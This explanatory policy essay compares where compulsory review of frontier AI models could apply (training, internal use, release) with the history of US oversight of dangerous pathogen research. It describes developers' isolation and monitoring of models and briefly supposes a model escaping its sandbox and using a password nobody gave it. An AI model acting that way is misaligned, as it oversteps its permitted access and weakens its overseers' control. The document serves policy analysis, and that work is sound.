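# Where mandatory review of AI should attach: training, internal use or public release

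## What is an oversight checkpoint, and where in AI development could it sit?

An oversight checkpoint is a point in the development of an AI model at which review is compulsory. The debate over such checkpoints mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It centres on three places for the review: the training run that produces a model, the model's use by its developer's own staff, and its release to the public. (Engineers also use the word "checkpoint" for a saved copy of a half-trained model, which has nothing to do with oversight.)

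Most people would first think of putting a checkpoint at public release, because ordinary products are checked before they are sold. Carmakers crash-test their cars, and toy makers check that a child cannot choke on the parts. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) accepts this approach for goods that mainly endanger their buyers. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, argues that powerful AI is different because a thief can steal an unreleased model, an employee can misuse it, and the model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended. Judging that argument requires knowing what happens to a model before outsiders hear of it.

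### From plan to update

Before training a model, the developer decides how much computing power to buy, what data to use and roughly what the model should be able to do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with help from more than 100 independent experts, the resources for building a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of US dollars. At this stage the model does not exist, so nobody can steal or misuse it. A reviewer could read the plan and any forecast of the model's abilities.

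The next stage is pretraining, in which computers adjust billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model predicts text and other data well. During this stage, the model processes only its training data and takes no actions, and only the engineers and researchers running the training can access it. But the weights now exist as files, and anyone who copies them has the model.

Post-training turns this raw predictor into something useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Many of the tasks require the model to run code or operate tools, so this is when it first takes actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with training in the research stage. According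 to a Japanese news report on that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI places its research models inside three layers of isolation. A sandbox limits what each model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. The company relies on isolation partly because training involves a huge number of actions that no person checks individually.

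Post-training also changes what there is to review, since a model examined at the end of pretraining would be considerably weaker than the finished one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that gains in ability since January 2025 had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier gains had come largely from bigger models and more data.

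Alongside all this, staff and sometimes a few outside evaluators test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour under conditions the developer controls. Before a model leaves isolation, OpenAI checks for particular failures, such as bypassing security restrictions. It also replays records of its staff's work with Codex, its coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave.

The developer's staff then get access to the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines this stage, internal deployment, as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. More people can now use the model, and it can have access to far more data and systems. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model in internal use at OpenAI can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, and OpenAI itself describes the step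 as a large change in risk. *AI Behind Closed Doors* sorts the possible permissions into reading, writing and executing. A model might read the company's research, write the code that will train its successor, and put that code into service without human review. The paper acknowledges that much of this was conjecture in 2025, because companies had published so little about their internal use. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described some of its own internal use in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a document on that model's testing and behaviour. It had come to use the model "quite broadly, often with greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction" than it had allowed earlier models.

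The version that staff use may also have fewer safeguards than the public version. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often run "helpful-only" models in-house, which comply with any request, because researchers get more out of them. This stage can be long. Stix and colleagues found that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and that it finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 but didn't make it public until early 2024.

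Developers release some models to selected outsiders before the public, or only to those outsiders. Anthropic, for example, released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 is available to a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. The same model can therefore be at two stages at once, and reviewers who examined only the public form would learn little about the partners' form.

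Public release can mean offering a model as an online service or publishing its weights. A developer that offers the model as a service keeps the weights, can watch how people use the model and can switch it off. It gives up all of that control if it publishes the weights. Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a set of recommendations that companies, academics and civil society groups drew up together, warns that after such a release the original developer cannot shut down the systems that others build.

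Development also continues after release, as developers retrain models, connect them to new tools and add new abilities. The Partnership on AI guidance recommends that developers repeat its checks after a significant update, such as adding video or a connection to live databases to a text model.

These stages overlap. The Claude Mythos Preview card mentions odd behaviour by earlier versions of the model in testing and early internal use, so people at Anthropic were working with it before it was finished. What staff learn from using a model often goes back into its training. When a model writes code for its successor, its internal use is also part of the successor's training. Kwon and Casper trace much of the confusion in current rules to an assumption lawmakers inherited from product regulation, that development and deployment happen at separate times. An internal system has no launch date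 and no customers who need a stable version, so its developer can keep adjusting it indefinitely. A rule that requires review before internal use therefore has to specify whether that use begins when three researchers try an early version or when the whole company gets access, and how much the model may change before the approval lapses.

### The four parts of a checkpoint

An oversight checkpoint needs a stage of development at which it applies, a trigger, and a reviewer with some power. The trigger determines which models need review, for example by the amount of computing power used to train them or their score on a test of dangerous abilities. The reviewer may be a government agency, an independent body or the developer's own safety staff. The reviewer's power can range from giving an opinion to stopping the work.

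OpenAI's published procedure has all four parts. The stages are the moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release, and the trigger is that the model is a frontier model. The reviewers are internal. A safety advisory group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises them. If the evidence falls short, the company says it will halt training or hold back a release. Anthropic likewise assessed the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview, checking whether the model behaves as its developer intends, before deploying it internally. These are real reviews, but the companies wrote the rules and can change them, whereas they could not change a checkpoint set in law.

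The fourth part, the power to stop, separates a gate, where work may not continue without approval, from several weaker arrangements that people also call oversight. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) comes close to proposing a gate at the training stage. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally that documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured and evidence-based argument that the activity is acceptably safe, though OpenAI treats this as a goal and does not claim that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

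A notice only informs the authority that something has happened or is about to happen. California and New York, for example, have passed laws that require developers to report serious incidents. Kwon and Casper read the deadlines as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

Periodic reports are due on a schedule, regardless of what the model is doing at the time. Both states' laws call for quarterly summaries of internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such disclosures cover a model's capabilities, its uses, its safety measures and the company's decision-making about it. A regulator would learn a lot from such a report, but the developer would not have to wait for anyone to review it before acting. A developer could put a model into use, extend its permissions and replace it between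 one quarterly summary and the next.

Continuous monitoring runs throughout the work rather than at a single moment. Nuclear plants in the United States have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and Kwon and Casper contrast this with how little any government sees of AI in internal use. Inside OpenAI, automated systems monitor everything its frontier models do in research and internal use, and a central control can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That is much faster than any approval process, so monitoring is not just a weaker kind of gate. A gate holds work until someone approves it, while monitoring, like notices and reports, lets work continue unless someone stops it.

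### What changes when only the stage changes

In an invented case, a law requires a government agency to review every model whose training uses more than a set amount of computing power. The agency may refuse to let the work continue. A developer called Larkfield is building a model that will turn out to be very good at finding security holes in software, though nobody knows this yet.

If the review takes place just before reinforcement learning, the agency has a half-finished model, a training plan and a description of the sandbox. It can insist on a tighter sandbox and better protection for the weights, but it is unlikely to discover the hacking skill, because most of that skill will come from the training it has to approve. If the review moves to the day before staff get access, with the same trigger, reviewer and power, the agency can test the trained model, find the skill and keep the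 model away from Larkfield's source code. But it is too late if the model got out of its sandbox in March or somebody copied the weights in April. If the review moves to public release, the agency also receives five months of records from staff use, including two occasions when the model used a password that nobody had given it. No test would have produced evidence that good, but the agency could have prevented both incidents with an earlier review.

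The recurring dilemma in deciding when to require review is that reviewers have more evidence the later the review takes place, but by then the developer has already taken some of the risk.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. The same difficulty arises in deciding when to review each new model. The report notes that new abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, which weakens any judgement based on a training plan. It also describes an "evaluation gap": tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world, so a review just before release relies on imperfect evidence too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited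 internal use of one model exposed failures that the company's earlier tests had missed, after which the company paused access.

OpenAI concludes from that episode that access should widen in small, closely watched steps. This would ease the dilemma because less is at stake while evidence accumulates, though the evidence would still arrive late. METR wants developers to test earlier and to forecast a model's abilities before training it, so that an early reviewer has more information. It is unclear how much either remedy would help. Forecasts can miss the very abilities that matter, and even a small trial puts at risk anything the model can access.

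Some steps in AI development are easier to reverse than others. METR observes that a company can end internal use of a model, or withdraw it from its online service, and the risk from that use ends too. Training is harder to reverse because the weights remain and somebody may steal them. Publishing the weights is at least as hard to reverse. On this reasoning, the case for a gate rather than a notice or a report is strongest just before an irreversible step, and at least one such step, training, comes long before release.

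Research on dangerous pathogens is the natural comparison because it too can do harm before any product exists. A virus can escape from a laboratory that never planned to sell anything. METR and Stix and colleagues both draw on this comparison. Over the years, the United States has changed its policy several times on whether to review such research before funding, during the experiments or at publication.

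## At what point does US policy review dangerous biology research?

In 2011 two research teams reported that they had changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. Natural H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent its paper to *Nature*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, had helped pay for the work. No federal policy had required anyone to ask beforehand whether the results might be too dangerous to produce.

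That question came up only when the papers were close to publication. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals print the main findings but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, and the viruses already existed. Fouchier had already described the results at a conference that September.

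Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the voluntary halt lasted about a year. Meanwhile, both teams revised their papers. In March the board reversed its advice, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The US health secretary accepted the new advice on 20 April 2012, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*, and both papers had appeared in full by the end of June. Because the experiments were already finished, the review could at most have kept the recipe out of print. It was too late to make the experiments safer or to decide that they weren't worth doing.

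### Fifteen agents and seven effects

On 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting to reconsider the papers, the government issued its first policy on "dual use research of concern", or DURC. That June, Patterson (2012) presented the policy to research universities on NIH's behalf in *Dual Use Research of Concern*, using the H5N1 work as the case study.

Much of biology is "dual use", meaning that someone could use it for good or harm. "Dual use research of concern" is a narrower category. The *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, from ASPR, the preparedness office of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), gives the 2012 definition. It covers research that "can be reasonably anticipated to provide knowledge, information, products, or technologies" that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security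 on a large scale.

Reviewers would struggle to apply that definition to every grant, so the policy applied two simpler tests first. Under the first, the research had to involve at least one of 15 listed agents and toxins, which Temple University reproduces in guidance for its scientists. Eight are viruses: highly pathogenic avian influenza, the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, Ebola, Marburg, the two smallpox viruses (variola major and variola minor), foot-and-mouth disease virus and rinderpest, a cattle plague that no longer exists in nature. Six are bacteria: those that cause anthrax, plague, tularemia, glanders and melioidosis, and the toxin-producing strains of *Clostridium botulinum*. The last is botulinum neurotoxin.

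The research also had to produce, aim to produce, or be reasonably anticipated to produce at least one of seven effects:

1. make the agent or toxin more harmful;
2. disrupt immunity to it, or the effectiveness of a vaccine, without a clinical or agricultural justification;
3. make it resistant to useful preventive measures or treatments, or harder to detect;
4. make it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
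5. change which species or tissues it infects;
6. make a host population more susceptible to it;
7. create or recreate an eradicated or extinct agent from the list.

Suppose a laboratory wants to know why a highly pathogenic bird flu virus rarely spreads among mammals. It plans to alter the virus and test whether it then spreads between animals. The virus is on the list, and the work may well change both how it spreads and which species it infects. Reviewers must then judge whether someone could directly misuse the results to do serious, widespread harm. If they judge that someone could, the experiment is DURC, and the laboratory needs a plan for reducing the risk.

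The same laboratory falls outside the policy if it changes its work slightly. If it only sequences virus samples from dead birds, it is working with a listed agent but producing none of the seven effects. If it runs the original experiment on a seasonal flu virus, or on the coronavirus that causes SARS, it is looking for the same effect that raised concern about H5N1. But neither virus is on the list, so nobody has to consider the other two tests, however dangerous the altered virus might be.

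Under the 2012 policy, according to HHS, federal agencies regularly reviewed research that the government funded or carried out, including proposals and projects already under way. An agency that found DURC would work out a risk mitigation plan with the scientists and their institution. If no plan could reduce the risk enough, the agency could ask the scientists to leave details out of a publication, classify the research, or refuse or end funding. The policy therefore moved review earlier, but an agency could still identify a project as DURC midway, at its next review.

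The second DURC policy, issued on 24 September 2014, made research institutions responsible for identifying DURC in their own work. HHS reasoned that institutions know best what goes on in their laboratories. The policy kept the same agents and effects. A principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project, now had to tell the institution about any work with a listed agent. A committee of at least five members, called an institutional review entity, then decided whether the work would have one of the seven effects and whether it was DURC.

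The institution had 30 days after that review to notify the funding agency, and 90 days after a finding of DURC to send the agency a draft risk mitigation plan. The agency approved the final plan. An institution that failed to comply could lose funding for the project, and possibly for its other life sciences research. NIH (2014) gave institutions until 24 September 2015 to set up this process. The duty applied to any institution that took federal life sciences money and worked with the listed agents, even when someone else paid for the experiment.

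### From a funding pause to a forecast

Less than a month later, on 17 October 2014, the White House stopped new funding for part of this research. Federal laboratories had just had a run of accidents, including a possible exposure of staff to live anthrax and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials in an NIH building. DURC is mainly about misuse, but these accidents raised the worry that a laboratory could accidentally let a virus out even if it kept all its research secret.

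The pause concerned gain-of-function research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* uses that term for any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, which would include a lot of harmless laboratory work. The pause covered only projects reasonably anticipated to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route. It didn't cover tests of natural strains unless the tests were likely to have that result.

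The pause applied at the funding decision. Agencies could not release new money for covered projects unless the agency head made an exception for work urgently needed for public health or national security. The government asked researchers who already had funding to stop covered work voluntarily. At NIH, an ad hoc committee of the agency's own scientists judged which projects fell under the pause, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know based on government emails it had obtained.

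Replacing the pause took three years. The White House issued guidance in January 2017 on what it called potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight, or P3CO. HHS adopted a framework to put that guidance into practice on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. (HHS had already introduced a special funding review in 2013, but only for projects likely to make H5N1 spread among mammals through the air.)

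P3CO required review of research that was reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, and it did not list specific agents. A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely to be highly transmissible, to spread widely and uncontrollably among humans, and to cause serious illness or death. It counted as "enhanced" if someone had increased its transmissibility or virulence. The framework excluded natural pathogens, however dangerous, as well as disease surveillance and making vaccines.

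The procedure started after a proposal had passed ordinary scientific review. The funding agency, usually NIH, decided whether the proposal met the trigger and, if so, referred it to a group of experts from across HHS, who judged it against eight criteria. The criteria included that no equally effective but less risky method could answer the same question, and that the likely benefits justified the risks. The group made a recommendation, but the agency made the final decision and could attach conditions to the grant. The main sanction was refusing or withdrawing funding.

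Whether a project needed review depended on the words "reasonably anticipated". Before the experiment, reviewers had to predict what the altered virus would be like and how it would behave in people. Nobody could test it on people, so they had to infer this from cells, animals and related viruses. The 2017 framework set no probability threshold, so two careful officials could have disagreed about whether a one-in-twenty chance of a dangerous result was enough. Because the framework exempted natural viruses, a project could also begin outside it and enter only after an experiment produced an unexpected result.

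The bird flu laboratory in the earlier example would probably have faced a P3CO review, because it was looking for spread between mammals. The same experiment with the SARS virus, which the DURC list did not cover, could now face one too. But a project that might make anthrax resistant to an antibiotic would still fall under the DURC policies, because anthrax does not spread between people easily enough to cause a pandemic.

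### Merging the rules, then suspending the work

By 2024, a laboratory might have to consult several documents with different triggers for review. That May, the White House published a single policy covering dual use research of concern (DURC) and "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" (PEPP). According to NIH, the policy merged and replaced four documents: the 2012 and 2014 DURC policies, the 2017 White House guidance and the HHS framework.

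The new policy sorted research into two categories. Category 1, the successor to DURC, covered a much longer list of agents, taken largely from existing federal lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also replaced the seven effects with nine experimental outcomes. As before, the work also had to meet a general test of serious potential misuse.

Category 2 succeeded P3CO. It covered work that could be reasonably anticipated to produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, whatever organism the scientists started with, and it added work that helps a potential pandemic pathogen evade existing human immunity. The policy finally defined "reasonably anticipated" to mean that relevant experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". This did not require high confidence, so a one-in-twenty chance would arguably qualify, but it excluded outcomes that were possible yet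 highly unlikely.

When proposing research, the principal investigator had to assess whether the policy covered it. The institution's review entity checked that assessment, and the funding agency checked it again before making an award. The U.S. Government's implementation guidance required a further department-level review of Category 2 proposals by a multidisciplinary group. Scientists also had to watch for covered outcomes during the work. An institution that broke the rules could lose current and future funding.

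Institutions had a year to prepare for the policy, until 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order defined "dangerous gain-of-function research" as work that seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes and could have significant consequences for society. It required federally funded work of that kind to stop until a new policy existed.

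Two days later, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that it would accept no new applications for such research, and it withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy. A notice on 18 June, which the University of Maine quotes for its researchers, said that for existing grants NIH would end its support for covered work by foreign entities in countries of concern or in countries without adequate oversight, and suspend the rest. It also required grant holders to search their portfolios and report what they found by 30 June. Grant holders therefore faced a review in the middle of their work, with very little time to identify the projects and no approval to apply for. The order also introduced the heaviest penalty so far, a ban on federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

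Two congressional bills from March 2025 would have created an independent board to review and approve federal funding for high-risk research, according to the GAO, which audits the government for Congress. The agency that wanted to fund a project would no longer have made the final decision.

### The ban of July 2026

The replacement took more than fourteen months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and the administration released it on 28 July. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, at home and abroad. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH director called this the first explicit prohibition.

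The ban applies to work on any biological agent if the work "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules;
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response to it, or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
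3. making it resistant to useful preventive measures or treatments, or helping it evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

These seven effects are nearly the same as in 2012, but then they led to a review, and only for 15 agents. Now they can lead to a ban, and for any microorganism, infectious material or biologically derived toxin that can harm living things, supplies or the environment. The policy describes this as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach, though P3CO and Category 2 had already dropped lists for pandemic pathogens. The test of consequences now limits which research is covered, as the list used to. Consequences that count include an outbreak that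 fills hospitals until they can't function properly, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. An altered crop fungus could therefore qualify, although no plant disease was on the 2012 list. The list of outcomes no longer exempts work on immunity that has a clinical or agricultural justification. Instead, a footnote tells reviewers to weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures.

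A category below the ban, called potential dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially result in" one of the same outcomes. The government may fund this work after a review. The policy defines "has the potential" as the 2024 policy defined "reasonably anticipated", including the non-trivial likelihood. Research therefore needs review if it has a non-trivial chance of a bad outcome, and is banned if the risk is substantial. The policy doesn't define "substantial", which gives reviewers a lot of discretion. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules worry about vague wording.

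Before submitting a proposal, the principal investigator must decide whether the work falls into either category and attest to the answer in writing. If the work might fall into one, the investigator and the institution's review entity do an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. A designated official at the institution certifies every application. The funding agency checks the attestations and looks for covered research that investigators missed. If the agency is still interested in a potentially dangerous proposal, it asks for a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan, and sends both to a new independent review body that serves all federal agencies.

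This body includes government officials and outside experts, in fields from microbiology to law enforcement and ethics. Its members must have no conflicts of interest. It has 90 days to make a recommendation, where practicable, or 30 days in an expedited case, such as a public health emergency. The funding agency still makes the decision. The body's main task is to ensure that a project will not cross into the banned category, if necessary by changing the experiments. Each year it may also audit up to 25 per cent of negative attestations, which are scientists' declarations that their work falls outside the rules.

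Review continues after a project is funded. Scientists must keep checking their projects, and the institution re-examines approved ones at least once a year. If a project unexpectedly begins to look like potential dangerous gain-of-function research, work should stop while the investigator and the institution analyse the risk and inform the agency. If it may meet the definition of banned research, the investigator must halt it immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. The definition includes the word "achieves", so a dangerous result is itself a trigger, even if nobody predicted it.

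The policy does little at the publication stage, where the H5N1 review took place. It suggests that journals consider stricter review of manuscripts on potential dangerous gain-of-function research, but requires nothing of them. A risk mitigation plan can, however, require scientists to alert a journal before they submit a manuscript.

The penalty comes from the executive order. Scientists and institutions can lose their current grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years, whether they hide dangerous research or fail to recognise and report it. Grant agreements must also state that compliance affects the government's decision to pay. An institution that falsely certifies compliance could then face a claim under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government.

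All this depends on federal money. An institution that takes it must report its privately funded work in these categories every year, but the ban doesn't cover that work. The policy only encourages institutions with no federal funding to follow similar procedures, and according to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would take legislation. The ban also excludes purely computational research, unless it involves a foreign country or entity of concern. The White House science office will instead convene a group to monitor the overlap between biology and AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The normal rules apply once a scientist proposes to make an organism designed on a computer.

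The procedure was not yet running in mid-November 2026. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days from 20 July to issue guidance, until 17 November, but another allows 180 days, until mid-January 2027. The review body was due within 90 days, by 18 October. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still advised institutions to watch for the guidance. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects the agency has flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until both the guidance and the review body exist. Some have been paused since the summer of 2025.

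| Policy or episode | Stage of review | Trigger | Who identifies and who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | Publication | None in advance; concern about two manuscripts | NSABB advised; the journals decided |
| Federal DURC policy, March 2012 | Proposal and periodic review during the work | 15 agents, seven effects and the DURC definition | Funding agency |
| Institutional DURC policy, September 2014 | Before and during the work | Same as in 2012 | Scientist and institution identify; funding agency approves the plan |
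| Funding pause, October 2014 | Funding decision; voluntary halt for current work | Work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals | Funding agency |
| P3CO, 2017 | Funding decision | Enhanced potential pandemic pathogen "reasonably anticipated" | Funding agency identifies and decides; HHS group advises |
| DURC and PEPP policy, May 2024 | Proposal, funding decision and during the work | Category 1: longer agent list and nine outcomes; Category 2: enhanced pandemic potential from any starting organism | Scientist and institution identify; funding agency decides, after department-level review for Category 2 |
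| Executive Order 14292, May 2025 | New applications and current work | Seven outcomes with significant consequences for society | Grant holders and agency identify; agency suspends or ends funding |
| High-risk research policy, July 2026 | Before submission, funding decision and during the work | Seven outcomes with significant negative consequences, from any biological agent | Scientist, institution and agency identify; independent body advises; agency decides, but cannot fund banned work |

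## How well did the biology reviews work?

Only four research projects reached the top level of review under P3CO, the 2017 framework for reviewing pandemic pathogen research before funding it. According to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, the expert group that examined them asked for changes to two and found the most dangerous parts of the other two unacceptable. The group was willing to object, but most disputes about these policies concern research it never saw.

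### Four referrals

The first two projects were bird flu studies older than P3CO. One was about how H7N9 viruses might come to spread through the air, and the other about how bird flu viruses spread among mammals. Both had passed scientific review in 2013 and then had to drop their gain-of-function experiments during the funding pause that began in 2014. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most research of this kind, referred them to the group in 2018. The group accepted both with changes, and NIAID released the money in 2019. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit of the framework, found that the terms of the two grants matched the group's recommendations, although the recommendations were not binding.

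The other two referrals came in 2019 and 2024. ASPR reports that the group found the work on enhanced pathogens unacceptable as proposed. NIAID funded the rest of the 2019 project and no part of the 2024 one. According to GAO, however, the group would have accepted the 2019 project with extra safeguards, and NIH funded it after a revision removed the enhanced pathogens. In both accounts, the risky experiments got no federal money. HHS doesn't publish proposals that it declines to fund, so outsiders can't check which account is right.

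HHS has not published how many proposals its agencies considered referring, so outsiders can't tell what share the four that were referred represent. Two figures give a rough sense of scale. NIH identified 21 projects or awards with experiments that fell under the 2014 pause. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), NIH also supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents on the DURC list. Most of those would not have made a pathogen more dangerous, and P3CO could also apply to pathogens that weren't on the list, so this is not a count of candidates for referral.

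A survey suggests there was more relevant research than four referrals would imply. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024) analysed answers from 520 people in the United States, mostly biosafety and biosecurity staff. In the survey, 126 respondents said their workplace did research subject to the DURC policy, and 63 said it did research that might generate enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Several of the 63 may work at the same university, and some may have read the definition more broadly than NIH did. Even so, 63 yes answers would be hard to explain if such research were as rare as the referrals suggest.

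The low number has a more favourable explanation. When a NIAID committee concluded that a proposal needed department-level review, the researchers could go ahead with the review, change or remove the risky part, or submit a new proposal. If they removed the risky part, the policy had worked, but the project never appeared in the tally.

Even less is public about reviews of DURC inside universities. Agencies send the White House a list of the DURC projects they support, with the steps taken to reduce the risk, but they don't publish it. The survey measured the opinions of people who run these reviews, not the risk itself. They rated how effective the policies were at reducing risk on a scale from 1 to 5. The DURC policy averaged 2.80 and P3CO 2.65, both a little below "moderately effective".

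### Four disputed cases

In October 2022 researchers at Boston University posted a study of a hybrid coronavirus. They had put the Omicron variant's spike protein on the original strain of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. In one experiment the original strain killed all the infected mice, the hybrid killed 80 per cent and Omicron killed none. Whether the team had made a virus more dangerous therefore depends on whether the hybrid is compared with the original strain or with Omicron.

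The DURC list contained no coronaviruses. The government also keeps a longer list of "select agents", dangerous pathogens that laboratories must register by law. It added hybrids of SARS-CoV-2 and the older SARS virus to that list in November 2021, but according to GAO, the Boston hybrid fell outside the rule because it combined two strains of SARS-CoV-2. The university's own biosafety committee reviewed and approved the work, and the city's public health commission also approved it. A NIAID official told the news site STAT that neither the team's grant applications nor its progress reports had made the experiment clear. Boston University replied that the hybrid was less deadly than the original strain. The university also said it had no duty to inform NIAID, because federal money had paid only for tools and techniques that the laboratory also used elsewhere.

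NIH's oversight of EcoHealth Alliance depended on reporting. EcoHealth, a non-profit organisation in New York, had an NIH grant to study the risk from bat coronaviruses, and passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH officials told GAO that the project fell outside P3CO because nobody had shown that the bat viruses could infect people, and because they didn't expect the experiments to make the viruses more virulent or transmissible in humans. After EcoHealth's second annual report described the construction of SARS-like hybrid viruses, NIH added a condition to the grant that work on a hybrid had to stop if it grew better than its parent virus by more than a set amount. NIH used growth as a proxy for danger because there was little data on how virulent or transmissible these new viruses were.

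This was a sensible trigger because it depended on a result rather than a forecast, but NIH had to rely on EcoHealth to report the result. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one hybrid had become sicker than those infected with the parent virus, and that EcoHealth had failed to report this immediately. EcoHealth's fifth annual report was due in September 2019 but arrived in August 2021. EcoHealth replied that it had described the mouse experiment in its previous report, and that NIH's online system had locked it out when it tried to submit the fifth report on time. NIH has said that the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2 to have become it.

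The penalties were erratic. NIH ended the grant in April 2020, long before it raised the late report. EcoHealth's lawyers called that decision "arbitrary and capricious" in their appeal (Krinsky, 2020). NIAID reinstated the grant in July, in a letter that also cited reports of serious biosafety concerns at the Wuhan institute (NIH, 2025). NIH later decided that EcoHealth had not adequately monitored the organisations it passed money to, and ended that part of the grant. HHS barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years in January 2025, more than five years after the report was due. The HHS inspector general also told NIH to improve its oversight of such work, as Fera (2023) notes in *GAO Finds Gaps in Framework for Pathogen Research*.

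In the mpox case, Bernard Moss, a virologist at NIAID, told *Science* in 2022 that he planned to move genes from a more lethal strain of the mpox virus into the milder strain then spreading around the world. GAO puts the fatality rate of the more lethal strain at 10 per cent and describes the milder one as rarely fatal. The select agent list included only the more lethal strain, and the DURC list included neither. P3CO did not depend on a list, but a reviewer would have had to decide whether the altered virus was likely to be "highly transmissible", which is debatable for mpox.

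A committee of NIH officials reviews research in NIH's own laboratories, so any reviewer would also have been a colleague of sorts. NIH did not require that committee to check in-house proposals for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens until September 2022, nearly five years after P3CO took effect. Republican staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee reported in 2024 that NIH had approved the gene transfer in 2015 and later misled Congress about it. HHS replied that nobody had carried out the experiment. No rule had required NIH to tell anyone outside the government about the approval, so Congress spent more than a year trying to find out what had happened.

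The 2025 suspensions raise the opposite concern, that a review can stop too much research. NIH says 40 projects it suspended that year are still on hold, and about half involve tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists don't usually consider the bacterium a likely source of a dangerous outbreak. Some of the other projects studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly. NIH has since paused at least several more studies.

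Review was triggered by a list of seven outcomes in President Trump's executive order, which applied to any pathogen. One outcome is resistance to treatment. Tuberculosis researchers often grow drug-resistant bacteria to learn how a drug works, which may explain why so many of these projects were flagged. NIH acted as the reviewer. Grant holders faced a short deadline and heavy penalties, so they had good reason to report doubtful projects. HHS told GAO that it would apply "the proper reviews" once the new policy was in place. The policy came out in July 2026, but NIH kept the projects on hold.

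### Six kinds of failure

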